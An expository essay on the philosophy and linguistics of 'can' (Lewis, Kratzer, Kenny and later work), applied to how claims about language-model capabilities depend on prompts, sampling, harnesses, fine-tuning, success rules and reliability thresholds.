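# What "can" means in claims about AI capabilities

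## How the meaning of "can" depends on the facts held fixed

Claims about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do often seem to conflict. One engineer may say that a language model, a program trained to produce text, can prove a certain theorem, while her colleague says it cannot. Both may be right, because what "can" means depends partly on facts that each speaker takes for granted and does not mention.

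Linguists class "can" with "may", "must" and "might" as modals, words for talking about what is possible or necessary. Philosophers have argued over "can" because much of the dispute about free will concerns whether people can do things that they do not in fact do. In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer reached much the same idea in different ways. They held that a person who says something can happen means that a certain set of facts does not rule it out, and relies on the listener to know which facts those are.

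### Lewis's Finnish example

In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, Lewis (1976) used an account of "can" to solve a puzzle. Tim, a time traveller, is waiting with a rifle in 1921 to shoot his grandfather. He is a good shot, the target is twenty yards away and nobody will interfere, so he can kill his grandfather. But his grandfather died in bed in 1957, and nobody can change what happened, so Tim cannot kill him. If both conclusions are true and they contradict each other, time travel is impossible. Lewis accepted both conclusions but denied that they contradict each other, and argued for this with an example unrelated to time travel.

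Lewis wrote that, unlike an ape, he could speak Finnish, because his larynx and nervous system allowed it. But he also warned readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter. He had never learned Finnish, so he could not speak it if that fact was held fixed too.

On Lewis's account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is *compossible* with certain facts, meaning that it and those facts could all be true together. His speaking Finnish is compossible with the facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not with those facts plus the fact that he has had no training. The facts that a speaker takes as given are the *held-fixed facts*.

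A zoologist comparing Lewis with apes may say that he can speak Finnish, meaning that speaking it is compatible with his anatomy. An employer looking for an interpreter may say that he can't, meaning that it is not compatible with his anatomy and schooling taken together. They do not contradict each other, because the employer is not denying what the zoologist affirms. Similarly, "It is noon", said in London, does not contradict "It is not noon", said in New York. *Contextualism and Ability*, a chapter of philosophy course notes, compares "can" with "everything". A traveller who says "I packed everything" is right even though her furniture is still at home, because she is talking about the things she meant to bring.

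Lewis let speakers hold fixed either a smaller or a larger set of facts, but he told them to choose one and objected to switching between them in the middle of an argument. The puzzle about Tim depends on that switch. Tim can kill Grandfather given only the rifle and the clear shot, but he cannot once Grandfather's long life is also held fixed.

Fatalists, in Lewis's view, make the same move in a way that is harder to spot. Lewis was not going to vote Republican the following autumn. A fatalist argues that it was already true in 1548 that he would not, and concludes that he cannot. Lewis replied that the fatalist disguises a fact about the future as a fact about the past, and that people leave such facts out when they say what someone can do. If the facts held fixed include everything a person will actually do, then nobody can do anything except what they do. Ordinary talk about ability is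 informative only because speakers leave some facts out.

### Possible worlds

The definition so far is slightly circular, because "could all be true together" is itself a phrase about possibility. Linguists and philosophers make it more exact with the notion of a *possible world*. *Intensional Semantics*, a set of lecture notes by von Fintel and Heim (2011), introduces the notion with the example of a desk with two coffee mugs on it. There might have been more mugs, or fewer. Each way that things might have been is a possible world, and so is the way things are.

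A world in this sense includes everything at any distance and any time, so a world with a third mug on the desk is a different world from ours even if every star is in the same place. Small changes also bring others. The handbook chapter *Modality* (2011) points out that in a world where the Eiffel Tower stands in London, grandparents receive different postcards. Philosophers dispute whether other worlds exist in any serious sense. Linguists mostly set that question aside and treat worlds as a way of representing alternatives, which is all the account of "can" needs.

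A sentence is true in some worlds and false in others. A fact therefore picks out a set of worlds, the ones in which it holds, and several facts together pick out the worlds in which all of them hold. Write F for the held-fixed facts and W(F) for the set of worlds in which every fact in F holds. Lewis's account then becomes:

"S can A" is true, relative to F, if and only if S does A in at least one world in W(F).

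"S cannot A" is true relative to F if S does A in none of the worlds in W(F). So "can" works like "some", and "must" works like "every", because what must happen happens in all of those worlds. Someone who says "can" rarely means that the thing happens in some world, however remote, just as someone who says that every student passed rarely means every student in the universe.

In the Finnish example, the worlds that share Lewis's actual larynx and nervous system include some in which he grew up in Turku and others in which he took evening classes for years. He speaks Finnish in those worlds, so given only the facts about his larynx and nervous system, he can speak it. If we also hold fixed that he never learned any Finnish, he doesn't speak it in any of the remaining worlds, so given those facts he can't speak it.

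Adding a fact to F can remove worlds from W(F) but never add any. So, by the definition, if S can A relative to a set of facts, S can also A relative to any subset of those facts.

### Kratzer's modal base and ordering source

Kratzer wanted to explain how one short word has so many uses. In *Perspectives on possibility modals*, Kaufmann illustrates the range with "cannot", stating what the speaker has in mind each time. Mary cannot be at the office, given what we know; she cannot work from home tomorrow, given company rules; she cannot take the train, given her goals; and she cannot sing a certain song, given her internal set-up. The first is a conclusion from evidence, the second reports a prohibition, and only the last describes an inability.

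*What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (Kratzer 1977) argues that modal words express a logical relation to a body of facts, rules or aims, which a speaker can name with an "in view of" phrase. "Must" means that something follows from that body, and "can" means that something is compatible with it. When a speaker leaves the phrase out, listeners get its content, which Kratzer calls a *conversational background*, from the context. This account is very close to Lewis's compossibility, but extends it from facts about a person to evidence, rules and aims.

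Kratzer was already addressing the problem of contradictory rules in 1977. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so relative to a body of rules that contradicts itself, everything must happen and nothing can. Facts never contradict one another, but rules and ideals may, and they also conflict with the facts whenever somebody breaks them. The encyclopedia entry *Modality and Language* gives the example of Robin, who has double-parked and must therefore pay a fine. If we hold fixed both that Robin double-parked and that everyone obeys the traffic bylaws, which forbid it, no possible world fits the description, and the definition gives the same absurd result.

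Kratzer's remedy, in papers from 1981 and 1991, was to use two conversational backgrounds. The *modal base* is the body of facts that determines which worlds are under consideration, which linguists call the accessible worlds. The *ordering source* is a standard that ranks these worlds from better to worse, and none of them has to meet it perfectly. Robin has double-parked in every accessible world, and the best of these worlds by the standard of the bylaws are the ones in which Robin pays. Kratzer reworked the theory in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012) and asks readers to rely on that version instead of the earlier papers.

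The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* gives the resulting condition for "can". "S can A" is true if and only if there is a world in which S does A and which meets two requirements:

1. The world is accessible, given the modal base.
2. By the ordering source, the world is at least as good as any other accessible world.

So "S can do A" means that S does A in at least one of the best worlds compatible with the modal base. The ordering source determines which worlds are best, and its standard need not be moral. For claims about what a plant or a person is able to do, a natural ordering source is the normal course of events, and the best worlds are those in which nothing freakish happens. Kratzer's formulation also covers rankings in which worlds keep getting better without end. When a ranking does have best worlds, as Kaufmann notes, the modal base and the ordering source together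 determine a set of relevant worlds, and "can" again means "in at least one of them".

In an example of Kratzer's, someone acquires land in a distant country and finds that the soil and climate are much like those at home, where hydrangeas flourish. She asks whether hydrangeas would grow on her plot, and somebody tells her, "Hydrangeas can grow here."

The modal base for the answer she received consists of the soil, the rainfall, the winter temperatures and the biology of hydrangeas. These facts are the same in every world under consideration, but much else varies. In many of these worlds nobody has ever brought a hydrangea to the country, in some the neighbours have a hedge of them, and in a few someone salts every flower bed. The ordering source, here the normal course of events, ranks the worlds with salted beds far down. The answer is true if hydrangeas grow on the plot in at least one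 of the top-ranked worlds. They do in those where somebody plants and waters them, so the answer was true, whether or not the country has any hydrangeas today.

Kratzer contrasted this with "There might be hydrangeas growing here", said by someone who knows that the country has never had contact with the regions that hydrangeas come from. The modal base now includes this history. No hydrangeas are growing in the best worlds compatible with it, so the sentence is false, even though the soil is as good as before.

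The same reversal happens if the speakers keep to "can". Suppose a dam under construction will put the plot under ten metres of water by spring. An agronomist who has tested the soil says hydrangeas can grow there, holding fixed only the soil and the climate. A neighbour who also holds the dam fixed says they cannot. The two speakers agree about the soil and would agree about the dam if it came up.

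With an ordering source, adding a fact can create a possibility as well as remove one. If the plot is in a desert, hydrangeas cannot grow there relative to the soil, the climate and the normal course of events. In some worlds with exactly that soil and climate, they grow in a cooled greenhouse that the owner has built and filled with imported earth, but those worlds are unusual. If the modal base also includes the fact that the owner really has built the greenhouse, every accessible world contains it, including the most normal ones, and hydrangeas can grow on the plot. On the simpler definition, adding this fact does not create a possibility, because the greenhouse worlds counted from the start. Understanding what somebody means by "can" therefore requires knowing the standard of normality as well as the facts, since the speaker may not have been considering an unusual arrangement even if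 it is compatible with all the facts.

### Why one meaning is better than many

Kratzer argued against the simpler theory that "can" is ambiguous, as "bank" is, and that speakers store one meaning for permission, another for ability and so on. *Modality* sets out her reasons with the sentence "John may watch TV", which may report what his father or mother allows, or what the rules of a dormitory or a prison allow. One separate meaning for permission is not enough, because there are as many kinds of permission as there are bodies of rules, and nobody has memorised a separate "may" for each.

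The phrase "in view of" supplies another argument against giving "may" many meanings. If "may" already meant "is permitted by his father's orders", the sentence "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV" would sound repetitive, but it doesn't. Someone who thinks "may" has many meanings therefore has to add a neutral one for sentences in which the phrase supplies the rest of the meaning. But the neutral "may" makes the others unnecessary, because context can supply the rest when the speaker omits the phrase.

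Other languages also suggest that "can" has a single meaning. French *pouvoir* and Italian *potere* cover permission, ability and evidence too, and the handbook chapter reports a similar range of uses for words of necessity in Malay and Cairene Arabic. The two senses of "bank" are an accident of English, and the same accident is unlikely to have happened to modals in unrelated languages. However, the chapter also cites statistical work by Nauze (2008) suggesting that such flexible modals are less common than linguists had thought, which weakens the argument. Individual words also have restrictions. "Might" is used only for what the evidence leaves open, and Kaufmann observes that "can" is not naturally used this way without "not". "Mary cannot be at the office" is a natural conclusion from evidence, but "Mary can be at the office" is not a natural way to say that she may be there. A defender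 of the single meaning has to add that some words work only with certain modal bases, and some philosophers think it more honest to admit several related meanings.

The outcome of that argument matters little for claims about ability. Both of Lewis's remarks about his Finnish concern what he is able to do, and no dictionary gives "can" separate senses for having the anatomy to speak a language and for having learned it. Even someone who treats permission and ability as separate senses of "can" needs a contextual parameter within the ability sense.

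The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar pair. One trained tennis player stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball. Another, equally trained, is miles from any court and has no racquet. Philosophers say that both have the *general ability* to serve and that only the first has the *specific ability*. They disagree about which notion is more basic, but the encyclopedia entry does not treat the distinction as mere ambiguity. In Lewis's terms, whether the second player can serve depends on whether the speaker holds fixed that she has no racquet.

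### What a sentence means and how a listener completes it

*Contextualism* about "can" is the thesis that the sentence "S can A" expresses different claims on different occasions because different facts are held fixed. It is a thesis about language and does not imply that S's abilities change with the conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly separates the study of abilities from the study of the sentences people use to ascribe them. Lewis had the same larynx and the same lack of Finnish lessons whoever was talking about him. Once the facts held fixed and the standard are specified, whether he can speak Finnish has an answer that does not depend on the speakers.

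The word "can" doesn't specify which facts the speaker is holding fixed, so listeners have to infer them from context, much as they infer whom "he" refers to. Anyone who knows English knows that "he left early" is about some male person, but the grammar doesn't identify him, so listeners look around or remember whom they were just discussing. They have less to go on with "can", because a speaker can't point at a set of facts the way one can point at a man. Mostly they rely on the topic. The audience at a lecture on primate anatomy will interpret "can speak" differently than the same people would at a job interview.

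Lewis wrote that context determines which facts are relevant, but sometimes not well enough, and he knew that a storyteller can influence the choice. He told Tim's story in the order Tim lived it, so readers learned of Grandfather's peaceful death in 1957 before they reached the ambush in 1921. He admitted that he chose this order deliberately, so that readers would have Grandfather's survival in mind as something already past. If he had told the events in calendar order, more readers would have said without hesitation that Tim can shoot Grandfather.

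Two people can therefore easily complete the sentence differently without noticing. If a phonetician who has just examined Lewis's vocal tract says that he can speak Finnish, a recruiter who has read his CV may reply, "No, he can't." The phonetician's sentence sounds complete, so the recruiter doesn't think to ask what it left out. The exchange looks like a disagreement about Lewis, and since each of them has good evidence, each has some reason to think the other careless. More emphasis will not help them. Nor will replacing "can" with "able", "ability", "capacity", "power" or "potentiality", which Lewis remarked shift in the same way.

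Putting the "in view of" phrases back makes clear what, if anything, the two parties disagree about. If both accept that Lewis can speak Finnish in view of his anatomy and cannot in view of his training, then they never disagreed about him. If one of them still objects, they may disagree about whether he once took a course in Finnish, which his old teachers could settle. They may also disagree about which facts matter for the job, and examining Lewis will not resolve that.

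Contextualism has rivals and unsolved problems. It is not obvious why replying "No, he can't" feels like contradicting the other speaker if both are right. Similar puzzles about "might" led Egan, Hawthorne and Weatherson to consider *relativism*, on which the truth of a remark depends on the assessor's context as well as the speaker's. Kratzer's condition for "can" also seems too easy to meet, since a hopeless darts player who might hit the bullseye by luck would meet it. Kaufmann still calls the compatibility account standard, except possibly for the "can" of ability.

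The engineer and her colleague may be in the same position as the phonetician and the recruiter. Perhaps she holds fixed only the trained model, and allows any instructions, any supporting software and as many attempts as it takes, while he also holds fixed a single plain question typed into a chat window. This diagnosis goes beyond what Lewis and Kratzer claimed, since they were writing about people and plants, and there seems to be no published work that applies their semantics to disputes about AI at length. The diagnosis applies whether or not a language model is an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents, and people may reasonably doubt that a model is one, but "Hydrangeas can grow here" is true or false even though a hydrangea is not an agent. The diagnosis does require a list of the facts that people tend to leave unsaid when they talk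 about models, which is longer than the list for a plot of land.

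## The conditions that an AI capability claim leaves unsaid

Claims about what a language model can do leave many conditions unsaid because a model does very little by itself. Its core is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Developers set the numbers inside the function, called the model's *weights*, by training.

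*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the sequence so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut to four words. The function returns 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A standard formula, softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. "All" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%.

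The function gives only probabilities for the next token, so somebody has to choose a *sampling method* to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "all". Random sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so about a third of runs continue with "the". A common refinement is to divide the scores by a number, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at 0.1 it rises to 95%, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The program then adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the function again, so one early choice can change the rest of the answer. With random sampling, a model may therefore solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, even though nobody has changed anything.

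The function also needs text as input. Somebody has to write a *prompt*, the text that the model continues, and a *tokenizer* cuts it into tokens. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish a problem from the text that presents it. In a test of addition, the problem might be the pair 23 and 34, which somebody has to turn into "What is 23 + 34?" or some other wording, and the wording can affect the answer. When a person types that question into a chat window, the model usually receives more than the question, because the company running the service puts a hidden *system prompt* in front of it. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long.

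A model always runs in some *set-up*, meaning one complete combination of prompt, sampling, tools, surrounding software, training changes, safeguards and user. Every result therefore comes from a particular set-up.

### From a plain question to further training

People who test models mostly use *benchmarks*, fixed collections of problems with a method for marking the answers. Each problem is a *test item*, and each attempt at one is a *trial*. Testers who want a model's best performance don't stop at asking the question. Their deliberate work to get it, by prompts, tools, repeated sampling or further training, is *elicitation*. The main kinds of set-up, in rough order of how much somebody intervenes, are these:

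1. Default prompting: someone asks as an ordinary user would, with no effort to improve the result.
2. Worked examples and expert prompts: the prompt includes solved problems, or instructions from someone who knows what works with this model.
3. Repeated sampling with selection: the model produces many answers, and a person or a program picks one.
4. Tools and a harness: the *harness*, or scaffold, is the software around a model that feeds it input, keeps its memory and carries out its actions, such as searching the web or running a program.
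5. More computing time: the model generates more text before its final answer, or works on the task for longer.
6. Fine-tuning: further training changes the model's weights.

The order is only rough. For example, many customers can raise a model's "reasoning effort" from a menu, which is much easier than writing a harness.

Worked examples in a prompt can help even when their answers are wrong. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that the main benefit of examples seems to be showing the model the task and the form the answer should take. The examples don't change the model's weights, so a model that fails without them and succeeds with them is the same model given a different prompt.

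How much repeated sampling helps depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts. If every problem is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, ten attempts are no better than one. Testers often report *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A high pass@k is most useful when there is a way to identify the right answer, such as a proof checker for formal proofs, and less useful when there is no such checker, as when a patient gets ten different diagnoses.

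The harness can make a large difference too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. It criticises published scores for naming the model but not the rest of the set-up. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also cautions that many such comparisons rest on single runs, with no check on how much the score varies when the same set-up is run again. On another benchmark that it cites, changing the harness moved the score by at most 4.9 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 16.8.

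More computing does not always help either. The same paper mentions a model that scored 57.8% under one harness and 52.1% under another that fed it 65 times as many input tokens. Higher reasoning effort does generally improve performance, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance adds that the gain depends on the subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics.

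Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. A tester who rewrites a prompt forty times against the same hundred problems may end up with a prompt that works only on those problems. The guidance therefore suggests adjusting the prompt on roughly 70 to 80% of the items and reporting results only for the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

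Two other conditions can vary at any point on the list. One is whether the *safeguards* are on. These are the refusal training, filters and access limits that stop a deployed model from giving certain help. A filter may still block a model's answer even when the model has expert prompts and a good harness. The other condition is who the user is. A chemist may notice that a step in the answer is wrong and ask again, while a beginner would copy it.

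What people can do with a model also differs from what the model can do alone. Harding and Sharadin point out that "Inexperienced programmers are able to create malware using M" might be true even if the model M is not able to create malware. A beginner may need the model only to explain one step. Researchers who study *uplift* measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it, which the model's own score on the task does not measure.

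### A schema for capability claims

The unsaid conditions fit into three parameters:

Whether "M can do T" is true depends on the set P of permitted set-ups, the success rule S and the reliability threshold r. The claim is true if and only if, in at least one set-up in P, M satisfies S in at least a share r of its attempts at T.

The *success rule* determines what counts as completing the task in one attempt, and a poor rule can give a false impression of the model. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Chen and colleagues (2023) on OpenAI's GPT-4, which seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update. It seemed worse because the marking method could not handle a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

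The *reliability threshold* is the share of attempts that must succeed before we say a model "can" do a task. It reasonably varies with the task. A firm that wants a model to answer customers' letters needs it to succeed nearly every time. For something like hate speech, Harding and Sharadin note, people may worry if the model produces it in any situation at all. The set-up determines what counts as one attempt. If a program draws ten answers and submits the best, the whole procedure is one attempt.

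P, the set of *permitted set-ups*, largely takes the place of Kratzer's modal base. The facts that a speaker holds fixed determine which ways of running the model are permitted. An employer who holds fixed that the staff will type questions into a chat window permits only default prompting. An engineer who holds only the weights fixed permits any prompt and any harness, and someone who allows fine-tuning holds fixed only that the work starts from those weights. The ordering source then excludes far-fetched set-ups. A prompt that contains the answer is compatible with the weights, but few people would have it in mind when they ask whether a model can prove a theorem.

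The schema's threshold has no counterpart in Kratzer's condition, which is met if there is one suitable world. Because sampling is random, a single set-up corresponds to many worlds in which the model gives different answers, and the schema requires the model to succeed in a fair share of them.

The schema is close to what Harding and Sharadin present as the orthodox analysis, a version of the account that they trace to Lewis and Kratzer, though no published work seems to state the schema in exactly this form. On the orthodox analysis, a model is able to do something if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who build and test models already think this way. In the schema, unlike the orthodox analysis, the range of conditions and the degree of reliability depend on the speaker. Harding and Sharadin find the orthodox analysis incomplete,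 and add a requirement about whether the model is, in a thin sense, trying.

### An invented example

Suppose that a model M looks for security faults in payroll software. Each attempt uses a program with one hidden fault, and M succeeds if its answer names the faulty line. In this invented example, M succeeds in 12% of attempts with default prompting, 55% with expert prompts and tools, and 90% after fine-tuning on old faults. Everyone in the example uses a threshold of 50%.

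The customer runs a small payroll company and pastes code into a chat window. The evaluator measures what M does when skilled people use it. The safety researcher worries that thieves could copy M's weights and train them further. The critic has seen the 12% figure and thinks the others are exaggerating.

| Speaker | Claim | Permitted set-ups | Best success rate | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
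| Customer | "M can't find these faults." | Default prompting | 12% | Yes |
| Evaluator | "M can find these faults." | Default prompting, expert prompts and tools | 55% | Yes |
| Safety researcher | "M can find these faults." | All of these, and fine-tuning | 90% | Yes |
| Critic | "M can't find these faults, whatever anyone does with it." | All of these, and fine-tuning | 90% | No |

The customer and the evaluator are both right, although their sentences look contradictory. The critic is wrong, because "whatever anyone does with it" includes the fine-tuned set-up, where M succeeds nine times in ten. If he had said only "M can't find these faults", meaning in a chat window, he would have agreed with the customer.

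Some of these results depend on the threshold. At 60%, the evaluator's claim becomes false while the safety researcher's stays true, and at 10%, both the customer and the critic are wrong. A stricter success rule, such as one that also required M to repair the fault, might lower all three rates.

### Where the model ends

The critic may reply that fine-tuning changed the weights, so the system that scored 90% is not M. Whether he is right depends on what counts as the model and what counts as its circumstances.

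It is usually easy to separate a person being tested from the conditions of the test. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Anyone testing him has to decide how bright the room should be, how long he gets with each vase and whether he may pick it up. These *background conditions* are clearly separate from Kevin.

For language models, Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model, and they identify it by its weights and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights combine. The tokenizer, the sampling method, the prompt and any content filter are all background conditions. They justify this with the general rule that it makes sense to count a feature as part of a model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations of that model. The tokenizer is outside the model under this rule because testers sometimes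 vary it, even though developers train a model with one particular tokenizer, which suggests that the two belong together. Some researchers, for example, have changed how the text is split up and got better results on a set of abstract puzzles.

Under the rule, whether a harness counts as a background condition depends on how someone uses the model. A researcher who runs one model under five harnesses treats the harness as a background condition, but a programmer who uses the model only through Claude Code, and judges it by what happens there, has no reason to separate the model from the harness. Harding and Sharadin add that when the surrounding software is very complex, for example when it chains many calls to a model, it seems appropriate to speak of a new model.

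Testers also can't simply measure the harness's contribution and subtract it. *SciWorkBench* (2026) compared four models on scientific tasks under both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's harness, and neither harness was consistently better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also found that the direction of the effect changes with the model. The choice of harness can affect which model seems best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across harnesses. Its estimates ranged from 0.151 on a web browsing benchmark to 0.852 on one about reproducing research, though the lower figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.577. The paper recommends testing several harnesses if the question is about the model, and treating the model and harness as one system if people will use them together.

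The rule awkwardly makes the model's boundary depend on testers' habits. If every tester used the same harness for a year, the harness would count as part of the model. It would stop counting once somebody tried another, even though the software had not changed. Harding and Sharadin could accept this, because they regard the choice of boundary as largely a convention. But it means that two people can disagree about what "M" refers to as well as about what "can" allows.

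The fine-tuned copy is a borderline case for a different reason. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, the critic is right that it is another model, because its weights are different. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one starting from the old one's weights. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, so turning the safeguards off by going back to a version from before that training means using a different model, while turning them off by removing a filter leaves the same model in a new set-up.

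The safety researcher still has good reason to attribute the result to M. Harding and Sharadin accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed might measure how hard an ability is to bring out. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions meant to distinguish fine-tuning that surfaces a latent capability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. In the invented example, the case for attributing the result to M is much stronger if M reached 90% after an afternoon's training on fifty old faults than if it took months of training on millions.

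A claim that permits fine-tuning needs to limit the amount. Without a limit, fine-tuning could include replacing every weight in M with the weights of a better model, so "M can find these faults" would be true of any model with the same architecture.

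## Objections to the account: luck, control and reliable success

On the account so far, a person can do something if she does it in at least one of the possible worlds that the held-fixed facts allow. Even people who are hopeless at darts meet this condition for hitting the bullseye, since they do hit it now and then and nothing about their arms or the board rules it out. In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny raised two objections based on cases like this and concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility. Much of the later work on "can" tries to answer him.

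### Luck at darts

Kenny's first case is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and could not do it again. Kenny says the player lacks the ability to hit the bull, but Lewis's definition implies that he can hit it. The facts that the definition holds fixed are all true in the actual world, so the actual world is always among the worlds they allow, and in that world the player hits the bull. The definition therefore implies that people can do anything they actually do, even if they do it by luck.

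The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a technical response to this objection. The principle that whatever happens is possible holds in the modal logic T and stronger systems, but not in the weaker system K. Someone who chooses K as the logic of ability therefore doesn't have to include the actual world among the worlds that determine what an agent can do. Kratzer's ordering source seems to give a reason to leave it out, since a world with a freak bullseye may not be among the most normal ones.

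Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, argue that a standard of normality excludes the wrong things. In their example, Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her claim is not clearly true. But Susie speaks English, so she clearly can say "The world is everything that is the case", the first sentence of a famous work of philosophy. It would be at least as unusual for a small child to say this as to hit the bullseye, so any standard of normality that excludes the lucky throw is likely to exclude the sentence too.

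Kenny's verdict on the lucky player is also open to question. Boylan points out in *Does Success Entail Ability?* that once a bad player has hit the bullseye, it is hard to deny that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds absurd to say beforehand, "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." Both observations suggest that success proves ability. Boylan rejects that principle because of a player who never misses the board but can't control where on it the dart lands. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the player will certainly hit one of them. If success proved ability, there would then be a particular region that he can hit on this throw, which would be hard to believe before the throw. Boylan's explanation is that the past is settled and the future is open, so nothing settles which region the dart will hit until it has been thrown.

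### Red cards and black cards

Kenny's second case is a person with a pack of cards, who we may suppose can't see their faces. If someone asks her for a card that is either red or black, she can pick one, because any card will do. But she can't pick a red card on request, and she can't pick a black one on request either. No analysis that appeals to a single possible world allows this combination:

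1. Suppose that "S can A" is true if and only if S does A in at least one permitted world.
2. She can pick a card that is red or black. So in some permitted world, call it w, she picks a card that is red or black.
3. The card she picks in w has a colour. So either she picks a red card in w or she picks a black card in w.
4. If she picks a red card in w, there is a permitted world in which she picks a red card. By step 1, she can pick a red card.
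5. If she picks a black card in w, then by the same reasoning she can pick a black card.
6. So she can pick a red card or she can pick a black card, which is what Kenny denied.

No step of the argument specifies which worlds are permitted, so changing the held-fixed facts or the ordering source doesn't help, as long as they stay the same from one step to the next. Retreating to K doesn't help either, because the inference from step 2 to step 6 is valid even in K. Some other modals do behave this way. Willer observes in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* that if Mary might hit the dartboard, then she might hit the top half or she might hit the lower half. The same goes for what she has permission to hit.

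The trouble comes from the word "some". If some card in a hand is red or black, then some card is red or some card is black. But every card in a hand can be red or black without all being red or all being black. The logician Mark Brown used this difference in 1988 to answer Kenny. On his account, as Willer summarises it, a person can do something if some available action guarantees it, meaning that she does it in every world the action might lead to. Drawing a card at random guarantees a red or black card, but not either colour in particular.

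The schema for capability claims has the same structure as Brown's account, except that it requires success in at least a share r of attempts instead of all of them. Suppose the only permitted set-up is a random draw from a full pack. Every attempt produces a card that is red or black, and half of the attempts produce a red card. If r is 90%, the person can pick a card that is red or black, but she can't pick a red card and she can't pick a black card, just as Kenny said. If r is 1%, she can do all three.

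### Trying and knowing how

On an older analysis, which goes back to David Hume, "she can do it" means "she would do it if she tried." This works well for Susie, who would say the sentence if she tried, though nobody can confidently say that she would hit the bullseye. It fails in other cases. A good golfer who tries an easy shot and misses may still have been able to make it. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but he may not if he tries, because he will start to concentrate on his breathing. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described someone whose aversion to red sweets is so strong that he is unable to touch one, although he would have taken one if he had chosen to.

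Mandelkern and colleagues repair this analysis by allowing the person to try something else. On their account, "S can A" is true if there is some *practically available* action such that, if S tried to do it, S would do A. The healthy man could try to work on a paper, and he would breathe normally while he did. The golfer could have aimed to the right of a certain tree. If taking a red sweet is not a practically available action for the man with the aversion, he can't take one.

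Which actions are available depends partly on what the person knows. Suppose Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons. Only the seventh wins a prize, and she doesn't know which one it is. She can press the seventh button, but it doesn't seem true that she can win the prize. On this account, pressing the seventh button doesn't count as an available action when the question is whether she can win, because she doesn't know that it is a way to win. A bystander who knows the answer may still say, "Lizzie can win the prize; she just has to push the seventh button." Mandelkern and colleagues accept both readings. The choice between them matters more if the buttons are in a falling plane and the crew are asking whether anyone can turn on the autopilot.

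Claims about what someone can do in general require that, in a suitable proportion of normal circumstances, some available action would lead to success. The suitable proportion depends on the context. For a difficult three-point shot in basketball, it may be enough that Stephen Curry succeeds half the time. This answers Kenny's card case for general claims, because someone may draw a red or black card often enough to count as able to do so, without drawing either colour often enough. For a single draw, Mandelkern and colleagues accept Kenny's unwelcome conclusion that one of "Leo can draw a red card" and "Leo can draw a black card" is true, though they hold that there may be no fact about which.

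The account also has to explain ability claims about things that don't try. A lift is able to carry 3,000 pounds, but it makes no sense to say that it tries to. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that such a sentence is about the lift's operators, and means that most people, in normal conditions, could load the lift, press the button and have it carry the weight. If we extend this suggestion to language models, "M can do T" becomes a claim about what normal users can get M to do, so it depends on who counts as a normal user.

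### Restricting what counts as doing it

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, keeps the claim that one permitted world is enough, and argues that context also restricts what counts as doing the act in that world. In his main example, Maisy doesn't know the combination to a safe. She can dial any number, including the right one, so there are permitted worlds in which she opens the safe, but in all of them she opens it by luck. When we say that she can't open the safe, we mean that she can't open it deliberately, as someone who knew the combination could.

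Schwarz supports this with cases that don't involve luck. A woman whose left arm is paralysed can lift it with her right hand, but we say she can't move her left arm, because we mean moving it with its own muscles. Anyone can press the keys of a piano, but "Charley can play the piano" means that he can play reasonably well, and how well he must play for it to be true depends on the conversation.

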